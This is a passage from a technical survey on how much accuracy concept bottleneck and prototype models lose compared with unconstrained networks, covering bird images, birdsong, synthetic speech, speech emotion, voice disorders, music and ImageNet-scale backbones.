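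The effect is also large in a much more accurate bird model. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) trained a CBM with all 312 CUB attributes on a frozen DINOv3 backbone. Species accuracy was 89.0% with joint training and 77.1% when the classifier learned from finished concept scores, although the second model's concept predictions ranked the images slightly better. With the usual 112 concepts, the accuracies were 82.8% and 69.7%. Corrupting half of the concepts at random eliminated nearly all of the second model's accuracy but hardly affected the jointly trained model, which could still use the exact sizes of its scores.

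About 12 or 13 points of accuracy thus depended on letting the species labels shape the concepts. The remaining 77.1% is still twice the audit's reference. Ramachandram's model had nearly three times as many concepts and a far stronger backbone, so it may describe the birds better. But its scores could also contain species cues that the backbone supplied without joint training.

### Which part of the bird does a score depend on?

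Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to check whether concept scores came from the matching part of the bird. The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and those for leg colour missed the legs. This happened with both jointly and independently trained CBMs. Saliency maps can be misleading, however, and they acknowledged that existing methods might not suit CBMs. Furby and colleagues repeated the test with a different method and found that the most relevant point was on average about 100 pixels from the labelled part, in images 299 pixels wide.

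*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of check into a score by measuring how often the labelled body part lies inside a 90 × 90 pixel box around the peak of a concept's heat map. Across eight backbones, standard CBMs scored only 11.7% to 26.2%. The most accurate of these CBMs, at 81.5%, had the lowest score. Like the misplaced highlights of prototype networks, most of these maps are not evidence about the named part, although they look like it.

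Each score in Saralajew and colleagues' BagNet-33 model comes from one known patch, so they didn't need heat maps. They counted a hit if the centre of the patch was within about 34 pixels of the labelled part. They tested only concepts that were present, that the model had predicted correctly, and whose body part was visible.

| Body part | Hits with class-level labels | Hits with instance-level labels |
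|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model used the head to predict labels for the rest of the bird. This works because the head is often enough to identify the species, and the species determines every class-level label, including the colour of the tail. Limiting a score to a small patch doesn't prevent this, since the patch can be on the head.

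Instance-level labels weakened the shortcut, but results for tails and legs remained very poor. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different body parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the patch was closer to the correct part than to the other one. The patch was closer to the correct part in 56.9% of cases with instance-level labels and 51.9% with class-level labels, where chance is 50%.

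### Hiding or changing the named part

In another test of grounding, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) blacked out either the part of the bird a concept describes or an unrelated part. A standard CBM's concept predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.113 on average when the relevant part was hidden and by 0.107 when an unrelated part was. For CEMs the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. In one example, the CBM's prediction of the tail's colour stayed the same after the tail was blacked out.

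Correlations between concepts probably explain much of this. Raman and colleagues also made artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, chosen independently so that the rest of the image gave no clue to a hidden shape. The standard CBM's predictions changed by 0.50 when the relevant shape was hidden and by only 0.05 otherwise, while a CEM's changed by similar amounts in both cases, 0.38 and 0.36. Carefully chosen changes elsewhere in the image could still completely reverse the standard CBM's predictions.

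Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts instead of blacking them out. Blurring the named part lowered the BagNet-33 model's scores by 0.44 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for a random area, so the scores do respond to local evidence. But the average drop was 0.76 for the head and only 0.14 for other parts, which again suggests that the model uses the head to score concepts about those parts.

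Blurring the named part lowered the CEM's scores by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a random blur lowered them half as much. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone checking the scores would have seen almost no reason for the new prediction. The scale may partly explain the small drop, since a probability close to 1 can stay close to 1 even when the underlying evidence weakens considerably.

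In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) changed a property instead of hiding it. They generated 38,400 realistic images of 33 bird species, each with one property replaced, and filtered out failures using human checks and a model that answers questions about images. Given an image of a blue jay with a yellow crown, the CBM in their example predicted a blue crown, along with every other property listed for blue jays. CBMs failed to detect the new properties reliably whether they were trained on class-level or instance-level labels. Better labels alone therefore don't seem to solve the problem, at least for combinations that never occur in training.

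### Training scores to use the right part

Better grounding does not have to lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues put part prototypes between the backbone and the concepts and added training losses that keep the features aligned with the image. This raised their score to between 42.4% and 70.5% without labels for the positions of body parts. Species accuracy ranged from 1.2 points below the unconstrained baseline to 0.6 points above it.

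This improvement may not carry over to other backbones. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to a CLIP backbone and measured only 27.6% accuracy on birds with the same box size. The other eleven CBMs they compared scored between 22.4% and 56.2%.

The paper's own model, EA-CBM, makes a map for each concept and uses the map's average as the concept score. Its training also uses the positions of the body parts, rewarding high map values inside the named part and low values outside it. On CUB, this raised the share of hits from 17.8% to 98.4%, while species accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.9%, so accuracy alone could not distinguish the two versions. The concept predictions didn't improve either, perhaps because the instance-level labels are noisy.

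The audit covers only CUB, but the results of Yan and colleagues suggest that poor grounding isn't limited to birds. On five other datasets, including faces, buildings and household objects, their model's hit rate ranged from 33% to 65% without the extra training and from 84% to nearly 100% with it.

Ramachandram's model assigns each concept to a body part in advance and learns where that part is. Labelling part positions on 27 photographs raised the share of correctly located parts from 8.0% to 52.8%, and labelling them on all the training photographs raised it to 70.4%. Species accuracy rose from 86.4% to 88.5% with the 27 labelled photographs and to 88.9% with all of them labelled.

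These models lose no accuracy, whereas limiting scores to small patches lowered the accuracy of the audit's model by 29 points. The difference is probably because these models both use vision transformers, in which the features at one position can contain information from the whole image. A map can peak on the wing while the features there also describe the head. To address this, Yan and colleagues added a training loss that makes a score fall more when the named part is hidden than when another part is. In a separate test on six datasets, hiding the named part lowered scores by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.10 to 0.84 without that loss. At the low end of that range, most of a score must still come from outside the named part.

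## How large are the gaps on sound?

On bird calls and synthetic speech, prototype networks have been more accurate than ordinary networks with the same backbone. Concept models have usually lost accuracy on sound. In a 2026 test on acted emotions, a model that received a written description of each utterance scored 33 points lower than one that received the recording.

### Turning sound into a picture and back

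A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 or 32,000 per second. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the list into short, overlapping windows and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. Each window becomes one column of an image. The software then usually groups the frequencies into bands that get wider towards the top, roughly as human hearing does (the mel scale), and takes logarithms so that quiet sounds stay visible. An image network can process the resulting spectrogram like a photograph. *AudioProtoPNet* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) turns five seconds of birdsong into about 625 columns of 256 bands each.

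A patch of a spectrogram covers a short stretch of time and a range of pitches, so a person can listen to a prototype as well as look at it. The simplest way is to play the training recording between the start and end of the matching patch, but this also plays any sounds at other pitches. To hear the patch alone, software has to convert it back into sound. A spectrogram records energy but not phase, which is the position of each wave in its cycle, so the software has to guess the phases. The Griffin-Lim algorithm, which Heinrich and colleagues suggest, starts with arbitrary phases and combines them with the recorded energies to make a sound. It then calculates new phases from that sound, combines them with the original energies, and repeats these steps until the sound's spectrogram closely matches the original.

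Prototype networks for sound predate AudioProtoPNet by a few years. In 2021 Zinemanas and colleagues published APNet, which, according to Heinrich and colleagues, classified speech, music and environmental sounds about as well as the black-box models of the time. *A Model You Can Hear* (Loiseau, Bouvier and colleagues, 2022) represents each prototype directly as a spectrogram, so it needs no translation from features. The model adjusts every prototype in ways a real sound might vary, then picks the one that best reproduces the recording.

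Each APNet prototype represents a whole clip. This works poorly for outdoor recordings in which several birds call at once, because a listener can't tell which sound the prototype represents. Each AudioProtoPNet prototype therefore represents part of a clip.

### Bird calls

Heinrich and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network for ten epochs (passes over the data) on recordings of 9,734 bird species, drawn from a collection of over 6,800 hours. They then froze its backbone, replaced the final layer with prototypes and trained these for ten more epochs. The network scores prototypes much as ProtoPNet does, but it measures similarity by the angle between vectors and skips prototype projection. The researchers show what a prototype means by displaying the five training clips that match it best.

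The test recordings come from seven collections of outdoor recordings, and several species may call within the same five seconds. Two measures suit this task better than ordinary accuracy:

- AUROC = the AUC for each species (the chance that a clip containing it outranks a clip without it), averaged over species.
- cmAP (class mean average precision) = a measure of how clean the top of each species' ranking is. For each species, sort the clips by score. At every clip that really contains the species, note what share of the clips up to that point contain it. Average these shares, and then average over species.

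Suppose a species calls in 2 of 100 clips, and the network ranks those two clips 5th and 10th. AUROC is 0.94, because few of the other 98 clips rank above them. Average precision is only 0.2, because the species calls in just 1 of the top 5 clips and 2 of the top 10. A network can therefore have a high AUROC and still produce many false alarms.

| | ConvNeXt baseline | One prototype per species | Five prototypes per species |
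|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| cmAP | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Highest-scoring species is present | 56% | 60% | 62% |
| Parameters | 97.5 million | 97.6 million | 137.5 million |

The version with five prototypes per species beat its backbone's original classifier on all three measures. Using ten or twenty did not improve the averages further. The gains varied a lot by place. AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on the recordings from Hawaii but only from 0.92 to 0.93 on the European ones.

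The baseline isn't fully matched, since the prototype version had ten more epochs of training and 40 million more parameters. Almost all of the extra parameters are in the prototypes, because each species has five lists of numbers where the original layer had one. These parameters can't be the main reason for the gain, because a network with one prototype per species is almost exactly as large as the baseline and still achieves about two thirds of the improvement in AUROC and half of the improvement in cmAP. The extra epochs are harder to rule out. They couldn't improve the backbone, which was frozen, but ConvNeXt's own final layer had no second round of training after the backbone's features were finished.

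Heinrich and colleagues suggest another reason. ConvNeXt averages its features over the whole clip before classifying it, so if a bird calls for only half a second of a five-second clip, the rest dilutes the evidence. A prototype keeps only the best match, which should help most in long, noisy recordings. Later tests with frozen backbones fit that pattern. The table compares a linear layer on averaged features with a prototype layer on the same backbone.

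| Test | Backbone | Measure | Linear | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds, mostly close-up recordings | Perch 2.0 | accuracy | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Animal sounds in long field recordings | Perch 2.0 | average precision | 0.415 | 0.502 |
| Birds from around the world, field recordings | Perch 2.0 | AUROC | 0.739 | 0.924 |
| Birds from around the world, field recordings | MetaPerch | AUROC | 0.811 | 0.946 |

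The first two rows come from *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), and the others from *MetaPerch* (Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer, 2026). On close-up recordings, where one animal dominates the clip, the prototype and linear layers did equally well. On field recordings the prototype layer did far better, even though the backbones had adapted to the linear layer, not the prototypes, during training.

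A better test of the averaging explanation is to let an unconstrained layer pick out the important moments too. Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?*, did this with an attentive layer, which learns how much weight to give each position. In one test with few training examples, on birds from the Sierra Nevada, AUROC was 0.586 for a linear layer, 0.760 for the attentive layer and 0.830 for prototypes. Letting the unconstrained layer weight positions instead of averaging them thus removed about 70% of the prototypes' lead over the linear layer. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) found a similar benefit without prototypes. With five of six general audio backbones, an attention layer that used every position did better than a linear layer on a single summary of the clip.

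So the comparison with ConvNeXt probably exaggerates the advantage of prototypes, but nothing in these results suggests that prototypes cost accuracy on bird calls. Prototype layers have even become part of the leading models. On BirdSet, the benchmark that contains the seven test collections, Chasmai and colleagues list these averages:

| Model | AUROC | cmAP |
|---|---|---|
| AudioProtoPNet (five prototypes) | 0.896 | 0.424 |
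| Bird-MAE (large version) | 0.886 | 0.440 |
| Perch 2.0 | 0.908 | 0.431 |
| MetaPerch | 0.906 | 0.438 |

Perch 2.0 and MetaPerch are general animal-sound models from Google DeepMind, and both get their BirdSet scores from a prototype layer. Perch 2.0 has four prototypes for each of its 14,795 classes. In the second phase of its training, the linear layer also learns to match the prototype layer's predictions, which improves the features for other tasks. The prototypes are meant to improve accuracy, whether or not a person can understand them.

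The best evidence on whether people can understand such prototypes comes from Heinrich and colleagues, who inspected prototypes for two species. For the mountain chickadee, one prototype matched the whistled song, two matched different parts of the "chick-a-dee" call and one matched the gurgling song. The fifth matched all three kinds of sound, so it had no clear meaning. For the yellow-rumped warbler, one prototype matched mostly background noise and two matched the same song. Neither set covered the species' alarm calls, so the network may miss a bird that gives only those.

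A warbler prototype also matched a recording labelled as a brown creeper, a species with no such call. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong, so listening to prototypes could help people clean up a dataset. But they inspected only two species and ran no tests with listeners. They also draw boxes around the matching sound as ProtoPNet does, so the boxes can mislead for the same reason as on images.

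### Synthetic voices

In *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026) trained a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-18 backbone to identify which of 54 programs generated a sample of fake English speech, and compared it with the same ResNet-18 without prototypes. Unlike AudioProtoPNet, their network has a backbone trained together with the prototypes and uses prototype projection, so the results include any accuracy lost to projection.

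| Classes | ResNet-18 | Three prototypes per class | Six prototypes per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 individual generators | 86.25% | 87.48% | 88.06% |
| 44 families of similar generators | 99.06% | 99.27% | 99.65% |

With six prototypes per class, the gap in balanced accuracy was −1.8 points for individual generators and −0.6 for families, meaning the prototype network was more accurate on both. The gain on families depends on the design, since four of the six versions that Negroni and colleagues tried were 0.1 to 0.2 points less accurate than the ResNet-18. It is safer to conclude that prototypes lower accuracy very little here than that they raise it.

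The prototypes give an expert a plausible explanation. For 38 of the 44 families, the most important prototype was centred above 3,000 Hz, where earlier research had found most of the traces that speech generators leave. The explanation can't be much more precise because the network's final feature map has only 3 positions for frequency and 13 for time. Each position corresponds to about a third of the spectrogram's height and 0.3 seconds.

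The network with six prototypes also did much worse on other languages, averaging 60.5% accuracy across 38 of them, compared with 99.7% on English speech from the same generators. Much of the drop came from four generator families whose English training clips all had the same speaker. When Negroni and colleagues excluded those families, accuracy was 89.1%. The network may have learned that speaker's voice as well as the traces of the generator, although its prototypes came from real training audio.

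### Emotions in speech

Zhang and Hain (2026), in *From Speech to Editable Concepts*, built a CBM that describes each utterance with a transcript, five measures of the voice, and the speaker's estimated age and sex. The voice measures are average pitch, average loudness, how much each varies, and speaking rate. Each measure takes one of five levels, such as "very low". A language model then predicts the emotion from this text.

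The descriptions come from separate tools that were never trained on emotion labels, so training the classifier can't add hidden information about the emotion to the voice measures, the way joint training can in an ordinary CBM. As a concept, though, the transcript carries far more information than a yes-or-no property, because it contains every word the speaker said.

As a baseline, Zhang and Hain gave the recording itself to Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio. They compared this with the same model reading the descriptions. The table shows macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over emotions, from 0 to 100, after they fine-tuned the model for each kind of input.

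| Dataset | Transcript only | Voice measures only | Best description | Recording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 11.3 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 78.7 | 33.1 |
| IEMOCAP | 70.3 | 45.2 | 75.0 | 82.7 | 7.7 |
| MELD | 37.2 | 13.7 | 38.5 | 41.1 | 2.6 |

In CREMA-D, actors speak the same twelve neutral sentences in six emotions, so the words give no clue to the emotion. All information about it has to pass through five coarse measures of the voice. These leave out breathiness, trembling, the placement of pauses, and the order of events. For example, a pitch that rises steadily and one that falls steadily over the same range have the same average and variation, so they get the same description.

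IEMOCAP consists of conversations between actors, and MELD of television dialogue. People in these recordings say different things when they are angry or happy, and a transcript preserves those words but not the tone. The gap is therefore small where the words carry most of the emotion. On MELD it is also small because the model scored only 4 points higher with direct audio than with the transcript alone.

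The comparison slightly favours the recording, because fine-tuning on audio also adapted the part of the model that processes sound. That adaptation can't explain most of the CREMA-D gap, which was already 31 points before any fine-tuning (24.2 against 55.0).

The model scores lower, but a user can delete one part of the description and see what changes. When Zhang and Hain removed the speaking rate on CREMA-D, 48% of the "neutral" predictions changed to "disgust". The actors tended to speak neutral sentences fast and disgusted ones slowly, and the model had evidently learned this pattern, which may not hold outside the dataset.

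### Voices and health

Clinicians already use terms such as roughness, breathiness and strain to describe voice problems. *A Concept-based approach to Voice Disorder Detection* (Ghia, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) uses these properties to tell healthy voices from disordered ones in recordings of 385 Italian patients. A language model extracted the concept labels from the doctors' notes. On 69 notes the researchers had labelled by hand, it made 20 errors in nearly a thousand answers.

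| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HuBERT, a pretrained speech network, fine-tuned end to end | 91.3% |
| Classifier given the true concepts | 90.5% |
| CBM with a HuBERT backbone | 87.8% |
| CEM with a HuBERT backbone | 87.3% |

The CBM's gap was 3.6 points, or about 14 of the 385 patients. Less than a point of the gap comes from the choice of concepts, since a classifier given the true concept values nearly matched HuBERT. The rest comes from mistakes in predicting the concepts, which the CBM got right only 84% of the time.

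Two features of the study help the CBM. Four of its nine predicted concepts are grades of dysphonia, the general term for a disordered voice, and one of those grades is "absent", so predicting them is close to predicting the diagnosis itself. The CBM also received five facts from the patient that HuBERT did not, including smoking and whether the voice tires easily. With the same facts, HuBERT might have had a larger lead.

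Chen and Hirschberg (2026), in *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, report no loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned an audio language model on clinicians' ratings of voice quality and had it score each recording from 1 to 5 on a list of voice concepts. A small classifier then used the averages and variation of each speaker's scores. For depression, it classified 86.2% of 116 speakers correctly, against 83.9% for the best earlier baseline, a neural network that used acoustic features. For dysarthria, a disorder of speech control, its accuracy was 80.0%, the same as the best baseline.

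These results are weak evidence about the accuracy gap. The lead on depression is a difference of about three people, and the dysarthria test had only 15 speakers. Chen and Hirschberg did not train the same audio model to predict the condition directly, so there is no matched baseline.

It is also unclear how well the scores measure what their names suggest. After fine-tuning, their average correlation with human ratings was 0.52 out of a possible 1. The depression result relied on a second set of concepts about speaking behaviour, such as slow tempo, and the model had no ratings of these concepts to learn from. An audio language model can also follow what a person says in an interview, so a score for "slow tempo" could contain clues from the words. The five-level scale limits how much the score can contain but doesn't rule this out.

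### Music

Chowdhury, Vall and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable Music Emotion Recognition*, built what amounts to a CBM a year before Koh and colleagues introduced the name. Their network predicts seven musical properties, such as melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic stability, and a linear layer uses them to predict ratings for eight emotional qualities. People with some musical education labeled the properties by comparing pairs of excerpts and answering questions such as which was easier to march to. The excerpts with emotion ratings came from 110 film soundtracks.

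The results are correlations between predicted and actual ratings. "Two steps" means that the properties and emotions were learned separately, and "joint" means together.

| Emotion | Recording directly | Properties, two steps | Properties, joint | Human ratings of the properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Sadness | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Average of all eight | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

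On average, the joint model lost 0.01. The seven properties clearly omit something relevant to anger, because even human ratings of them predicted it much worse than the recording did. Yet the network's predictions of the properties did better than the human ratings, at 0.72 and 0.76 against 0.65. This looks like concept leakage, although noise in the human ratings would have a similar effect.

The average loss was larger in a stricter test. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) retrained the models and tested them on excerpts used neither for training nor for deciding when to stop training. The correlation was 0.73 for the direct model and 0.67 for the joint concept model. They also trained a network with the same seven-number bottleneck but without the property labels, and it reached 0.70. So about half of the loss came from reducing the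 music to seven numbers, and half from requiring those numbers to match named properties. The differences are approximate because each figure varied by about 0.02 between runs.

Hoedt and colleagues also found a benefit. When they added tiny changes to the recordings, chosen to make the predictions as wrong as possible, the concept model's errors grew much less than those of either unconstrained network. It withstood the changes about as well as networks trained specifically to resist them. Those networks had correlations of 0.66 and 0.67, so the concept model gave similar protection with a similar loss in correlation, and it also provided readable explanations.

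Using more properties doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Semantic-Aware Interpretable Multimodal Music Auto-Tagging* (Patakis, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2025) tags songs using about 400 named features of their sound, harmony and lyrics, and compares simpler classifiers on these features with a transformer that processes the audio and lyrics directly.

| Dataset | Measure | Transformer | Best result with named features |
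|---|---|---|---|
| MTG-Jamendo | AUROC | 0.759 | 0.770 |
| Music4All | accuracy | 57.3% | 48.6% |
| AudioSet (308 clips) | accuracy | 58.7% | 50.0% |

The features were slightly ahead on one dataset and almost 9 points behind on the other two. Many of the features are measurements of the spectrum that few listeners could interpret. When Patakis and colleagues kept only 67 features with more familiar meanings, the best accuracy on Music4All was 46.8%, a gap of 10.5 points.

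### Why prototypes lose less than words

A prototype layer puts few limits on what the network can use. AudioProtoPNet has almost 49,000 prototypes, and training can shape each one into whatever pattern best separates the species. A prototype can match patterns that have no everyday name, such as the traces a speech generator leaves above 3,000 Hz.

People choose concepts before training from existing words, which describe only part of a sound. A model loses less accuracy when these words capture more of the information needed for the task. The loss is large for acted emotions, where five averages represent a whole performance, and small for voice disorders, where clinicians chose the terms for nearly the same task. The pattern was the same on images, where CBMs did well on knee X-rays and hard concept models failed when the concept set was incomplete.

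The tasks may also explain some of the difference. Birds and speech generators produce short, repeated patterns, which suit prototype networks because they look for the best-matching patch. Emotion can depend on how a whole sentence unfolds, so a prototype network might also lose accuracy on emotion tasks. None of these studies trained both kinds of model on the same recordings with the same backbone, so their results can't separate the effect of the task from that of the method.

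As with images, someone still has to work out what each prototype means. Heinrich and colleagues suggest labelling recordings by type of call as well as by species, which would give the network named sounds to learn. Most bird recordings have only a species label, so someone would have to listen to them again to add the call types.

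## Have larger backbones and datasets narrowed the gaps on images?

With recent backbones, the most accurate prototype and concept models come within half a percentage point of a linear probe on ImageNet and Places365, and within about two points on birds and cars. The gaps have narrowed in points, but because the baselines have also improved, the best interpretable models still make roughly 10% more errors than the baselines on birds, much as they did in 2018. Some of the small gaps are poor evidence that a model uses its concepts, because a CBM can come close to a linear probe even when its concepts are random strings of letters.

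### Four backbones on ImageNet-100

The clearest comparison across backbones comes from Tapli and colleagues, who call their set of methods CBM-Suite. They trained CBMs on four frozen backbones, using 4,751 concepts generated by GPT-3. As in the label-free CBM, they trained a small concept network to match a vision-language model's scores. They did this separately with CLIP, SigLIP, FLAIR and SAIL.

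| Backbone | Linear probe | CBM, best vision-language model | Gap (points) | Rise in errors | CBM with SAIL | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 90.12% | 1.2 | 14% | 85.56% | 5.7 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 92.22% | 0.5 | 7% | 89.28% | 3.4 |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | 0.4 | 7% | 88.40% | 5.7 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 0.4 | 12% | 93.56% | 3.0 |

When the backbone changed from ResNet-50 to Perception Encoder, a 2025 backbone, the best CBM gained 6.0 points and the probe gained 5.3. Most of the CBM's improvement therefore came from better features, and the rest narrowed its gap to the probe from 1.2 points to 0.4. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so on 100 classes these gaps are about 59 and 21 images. The percentage by which the CBM's errors exceed the probe's hardly changed, because the probe makes so few errors with Perception Encoder.

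The choice of vision-language model affects the gap more than the choice of backbone. With SAIL, the gap was at least 3 points on every backbone. The relative gap was largest on the two most accurate backbones, where the CBM made almost twice as many errors as the probe. The smaller gaps also make the CBMs look slightly better than they are, because each is the best of four results on its backbone.

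### When the words don't matter

A CBM can have a small gap for a purely algebraic reason. Many recent CBMs, including the label-free CBM, compute their concept scores with a linear layer and then apply a linear classifier. Let x be the list of d features from the backbone, W_c the weights of the concept layer and W_f the weights of the classifier. Then

class scores = W_f (W_c x) = (W_f W_c) x

With ResNet-50 and the concept list above, the sizes are:

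- x: 2,048 features
- W_c: 4,751 × 2,048, with one row per concept
- W_f: 100 × 4,751, with one row per class
- W_f W_c: 100 × 2,048, the same size as a linear probe

The two layers multiply into one, so the CBM is a linear probe in two steps. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

The concepts don't restrict the CBM if W_c has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). This requires at least d concepts. The CBM can copy a probe with weights W if every row of W is a weighted sum of the rows of W_c, and at rank d this holds for every probe. The CBM then copies the probe by using the classifier W_f = W W_c⁺, where W_c⁺ = (W_cᵀ W_c)⁻¹ W_cᵀ reverses the concept layer.

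Suppose the backbone supplies two features, a and b, and the class depends only on a. The concept layer outputs a + b under the name "magistrate" and a − b under the name "emperors". The classifier can recover a exactly by averaging the two scores, and the resulting explanation is that the image shows a magistrate and emperors. If "magistrate" were the only concept, the classifier would receive only a + b and could not separate the two features.

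Srivastava and colleagues had proved the same thing for concept layers made of random numbers. The algebra shows that a trained concept layer has the same weakness if its rank is high enough. Tapli and colleagues don't state this condition, so their conclusion is less general than it sounds. Their list for CUB has only 370 concepts, fewer than the 512 features of a ResNet-18, so a concept layer built from it can't reproduce some probes. A limit on the number of concepts per class further restricts which probes it can reproduce.

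Their experiment on ImageNet-100 confirms the problem in a setting where the condition can hold. They replaced the concepts with 2,500 random strings such as "yeoxs" and, in a separate test, with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Linear CBMs were still more than 85% accurate with either list.

### What a non-linear layer changes

To make the words matter, Tapli and colleagues gave the concept network two layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Random strings then lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by about 25 points, and the results varied more from run to run.

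Accuracy is still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. This is probably because an image's similarity to a meaningless string still depends on the image, so a few thousand such similarities contain plenty of information about it.

With the fix, the class scores are W_f W₂ ReLU(W₁ x), but W_f and W₂ still multiply into a single matrix. If there are enough concepts, the classifier can act as a linear probe on the hidden values ReLU(W₁ x), regardless of what the concepts are named. The hidden layer is trained on the concept scores, so a bad concept list now produces worse hidden values and lower accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee that each decision depends on the named concepts.

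The non-linear layer lowers accuracy even with sensible concepts. To win some of it back, the researchers used distillation, which trains the final layer to imitate the linear probe as well as to predict the true labels:

loss = α · (cross-entropy + penalty on the weights) + β · T² · (difference from the probe's probabilities)

The temperature T divides the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 2. The higher temperature gives the CBM a clearer signal about which wrong classes the probe scores highly, such as malamute for a photograph of a husky. On ImageNet-100, α and β were both 1 and T was 2.

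| Concept network (ResNet-50, SAIL) | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

Distillation recovered 3.3 of the 9 points that separated the non-linear CBM from the probe. On Places365 it recovered only 1.8 of 13.7 points, leaving the CBM at 35.4% and the probe at 47.3%. The concepts may not account for all of the remaining 12 points, because the penalty on the weights favours a sparse final layer. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, a sparse final layer lowered accuracy on Places365 even without concepts.

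Distillation can't add class information to the scores because the concept network has finished training by this stage, but it can train the final layer to use any that has already leaked into them. Tapli and colleagues did not check their distilled models for leakage and say that this still needs to be done.

They also ran the random-string test only with SAIL, whereas the gaps of 0.4 to 1.2 points come from CLIP and SigLIP. Their measure of concept quality gives some reason to doubt those results. For each image, it converts the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and computes the entropy, which is at most 4.61 and falls when a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet-100, the entropy with SAIL was 3.66 for the relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law. With CLIP it was 4.48 for both, and on CUB it was slightly lower for Roman law (4.42) than for the real bird attributes (4.46). The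 problem may be the measure rather than CLIP. But until someone repeats the random-string test with CLIP and SigLIP, the smallest gaps in the first table are weak evidence that using named concepts barely reduces accuracy.

### Prototype networks on newer backbones

ProtoViT showed that part-prototype networks can work on transformers. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProtoViT with a DeiT-Small backbone reached 85.4% accuracy on birds, 1.5 points below the unconstrained DeiT-Small, and 91.8% on cars, 1.9 points above it. These gaps are similar to TesNet's, but the backbone is more accurate.

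ProtoQuant, their own network, leaves the backbone frozen and trains in two stages. It first learns a codebook, a list of typical patch features, without class labels, by repeatedly moving each entry towards the patches closest to it. The network then scores every patch against every entry, applies a softmax across the entries, and keeps each entry's highest score in the image. Each class score is a weighted sum of these highest scores, with no negative weights. The codebook usually has about 10 entries per class, or 10,000 for ImageNet.

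ImageNet had been a weak point for prototype networks. The table includes InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method that also keeps the backbone frozen.

| Backbone | Baseline on ImageNet | ProtoQuant | Gap (points) | InfoDisent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | 3.0 | 67.80% | 13.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | 1.3 | 82.80% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70% | 80.13% | 0.6 | 79.20% | 1.5 |

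The unconstrained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are about equally accurate, yet the gap is 3.0 points on one and 0.6 on the other. So a small gap doesn't simply follow from a more accurate backbone, and the kind of features seems to matter as well. (The usual version of this ViT-B/16 scores 81.07%, which would make the gap 0.9.)

ProtoQuant did about as well on smaller datasets. On birds, the gap was 2.0 points with ResNet-50, 0.8 with ConvNeXt-Tiny and zero with DeiT-Small. On cars, the gap ranged from 0.8 to −1.1 points.

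The models in these results let every prototype contribute to every class, which makes their explanations long. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the 10 most important prototypes per class, the ConvNeXt-Tiny version's accuracy on birds fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training brought it back to 86.1%, which is 2.3 points below the unconstrained network. This 2.3-point gap is the fairest to compare with ProtoPNet's, since ProtoPNet also has 10 prototypes per class. It lost up to 3.5 points in its original tests.

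### Parts learned without labels

DisParQ comes closest to its baseline on ImageNet. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, built it on a frozen DINOv2 and used no class labels to learn its parts. It describes an image in four steps:

1. It compares the features at 32 × 32 positions with 1,024 learned part concepts and selects 16 of them for the image.
2. It assigns every position to exactly one of the 16.
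3. For each selected part, it picks a code for its appearance, such as what type of wheel this is.
4. A small transformer uses this description to reconstruct the backbone's own summary of the image.

A linear probe on the reconstruction then predicts the class. Its accuracy was 83.2% on ImageNet and 55.3% on Places365, compared with 83.4% and 55.4% for a probe on DINOv2 itself.

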